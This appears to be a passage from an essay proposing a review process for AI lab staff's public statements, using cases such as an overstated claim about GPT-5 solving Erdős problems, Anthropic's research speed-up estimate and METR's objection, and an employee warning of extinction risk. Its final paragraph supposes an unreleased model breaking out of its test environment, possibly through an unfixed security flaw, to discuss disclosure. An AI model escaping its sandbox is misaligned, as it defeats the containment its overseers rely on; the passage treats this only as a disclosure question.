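Weil's post claimed a "first" and came from a vice president, so two readers would have checked it. Either could have caught the mistake by asking to see one of the ten solutions, and might have suggested writing "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that a well-known website still listed as open." The check would have taken minutes, and a few hours' delay would hardly have mattered for news about old papers. But Weil would have had to submit the post, and he might not have, because he thought he was passing on a colleague's news. This is why the exemption covers only exact quotations. Weil could have quoted Mark Sellke's post word for word without a review, and doing so would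 have avoided the mistake.

Under this review, a panel and an outside evaluator would have checked the "factor of 2" sentence. Comparing it with Anthropic's less certain private text should have led them to object. A better public sentence would have been: "Our central estimate is just below 2, and it is more likely too high than too low, but we may already have passed 2." If the secrecy reviewer refused to release the estimate, using METR's "roughly two" instead would have given rivals little more information than the published sentence did.

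An internal panel might still have approved the original claim, because "not yet" was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess. The outside evaluator matters more here, but METR published its objection almost twelve weeks after the report. An evaluator should be free to publish a one-paragraph objection on the day of release and the full review later.

Readers might have been better prepared for METR's November findings if the August sentence had been plainer. Mowshowitz was struck by how many people the findings surprised, including METR's own team, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also thinks those people should have expected the findings from what the labs had already said. If he's right, the August wording doesn't fully explain their surprise. Brinsa reports that after METR published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish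 wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". His sentence is vague, but it doesn't suggest a speed-up either above or below 2 times.

Suppose the executive thinks the invented forecast that Heron 4 "will be doing a professional mathematician's job by next summer" is 80% likely to come true, while the lab's forecasters put it at 30%. A reader could press the executive to adopt the lower figure, or to say only that progress is "hard to predict". Either change would make the post more cautious but hide the disagreement from the public. The executive could instead write: "I think this will probably happen by next summer. Our forecasting team thinks it probably won't." METR did something similar when it attributed its conclusion about Anthropic to most of its team, which made clear that some members disagreed.

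The lab's lawyers might not like that version, because it records that the executive knew of a less optimistic forecast. The procedure can't stop an executive from saying the original sentence in a live interview, but the readers could agree on a few figures with the executive beforehand, and the lab could post a correction the same day. If the executive ignores the readers, as Elon Musk often ignored the rules on his Tesla posts, the log will still record that.

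Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, warned in September that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the decade. This is an opinion about AI in general, so nobody should review it. A reviewer who asked him to change his number to match the company's would have removed the most useful part of the warning, which was what one well-informed person at Anthropic believed. He also said that the risk from current models was low, which is a claim about the lab's own models that he could have supported by quoting Anthropic's risk report.

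Policy demands should be exempt for the same reason. In September, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reported that industry insiders were calling for enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence, as another researcher quit, warning of existential risk. If a lab's staff come to believe they must resign before saying such things, its review has failed, even if the remaining posts are accurate.

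A harder case would be an employee who wants to write, "Our unreleased model broke out of its test environment last week." Two accuracy readers would have two days to check whether this happened and whether "broke out" is a fair description. They could not extend that deadline, even if the lab wanted a longer delay to hide the incident. The secrecy reviewer could still hold the post, and might have good reason to if the model used an unfixed security flaw. A reviewer who holds the post should tell the employee which secret the sentence would reveal and when the lab expects to lift the hold. The employee would still be free to report the incident to a regulator in the meantime.
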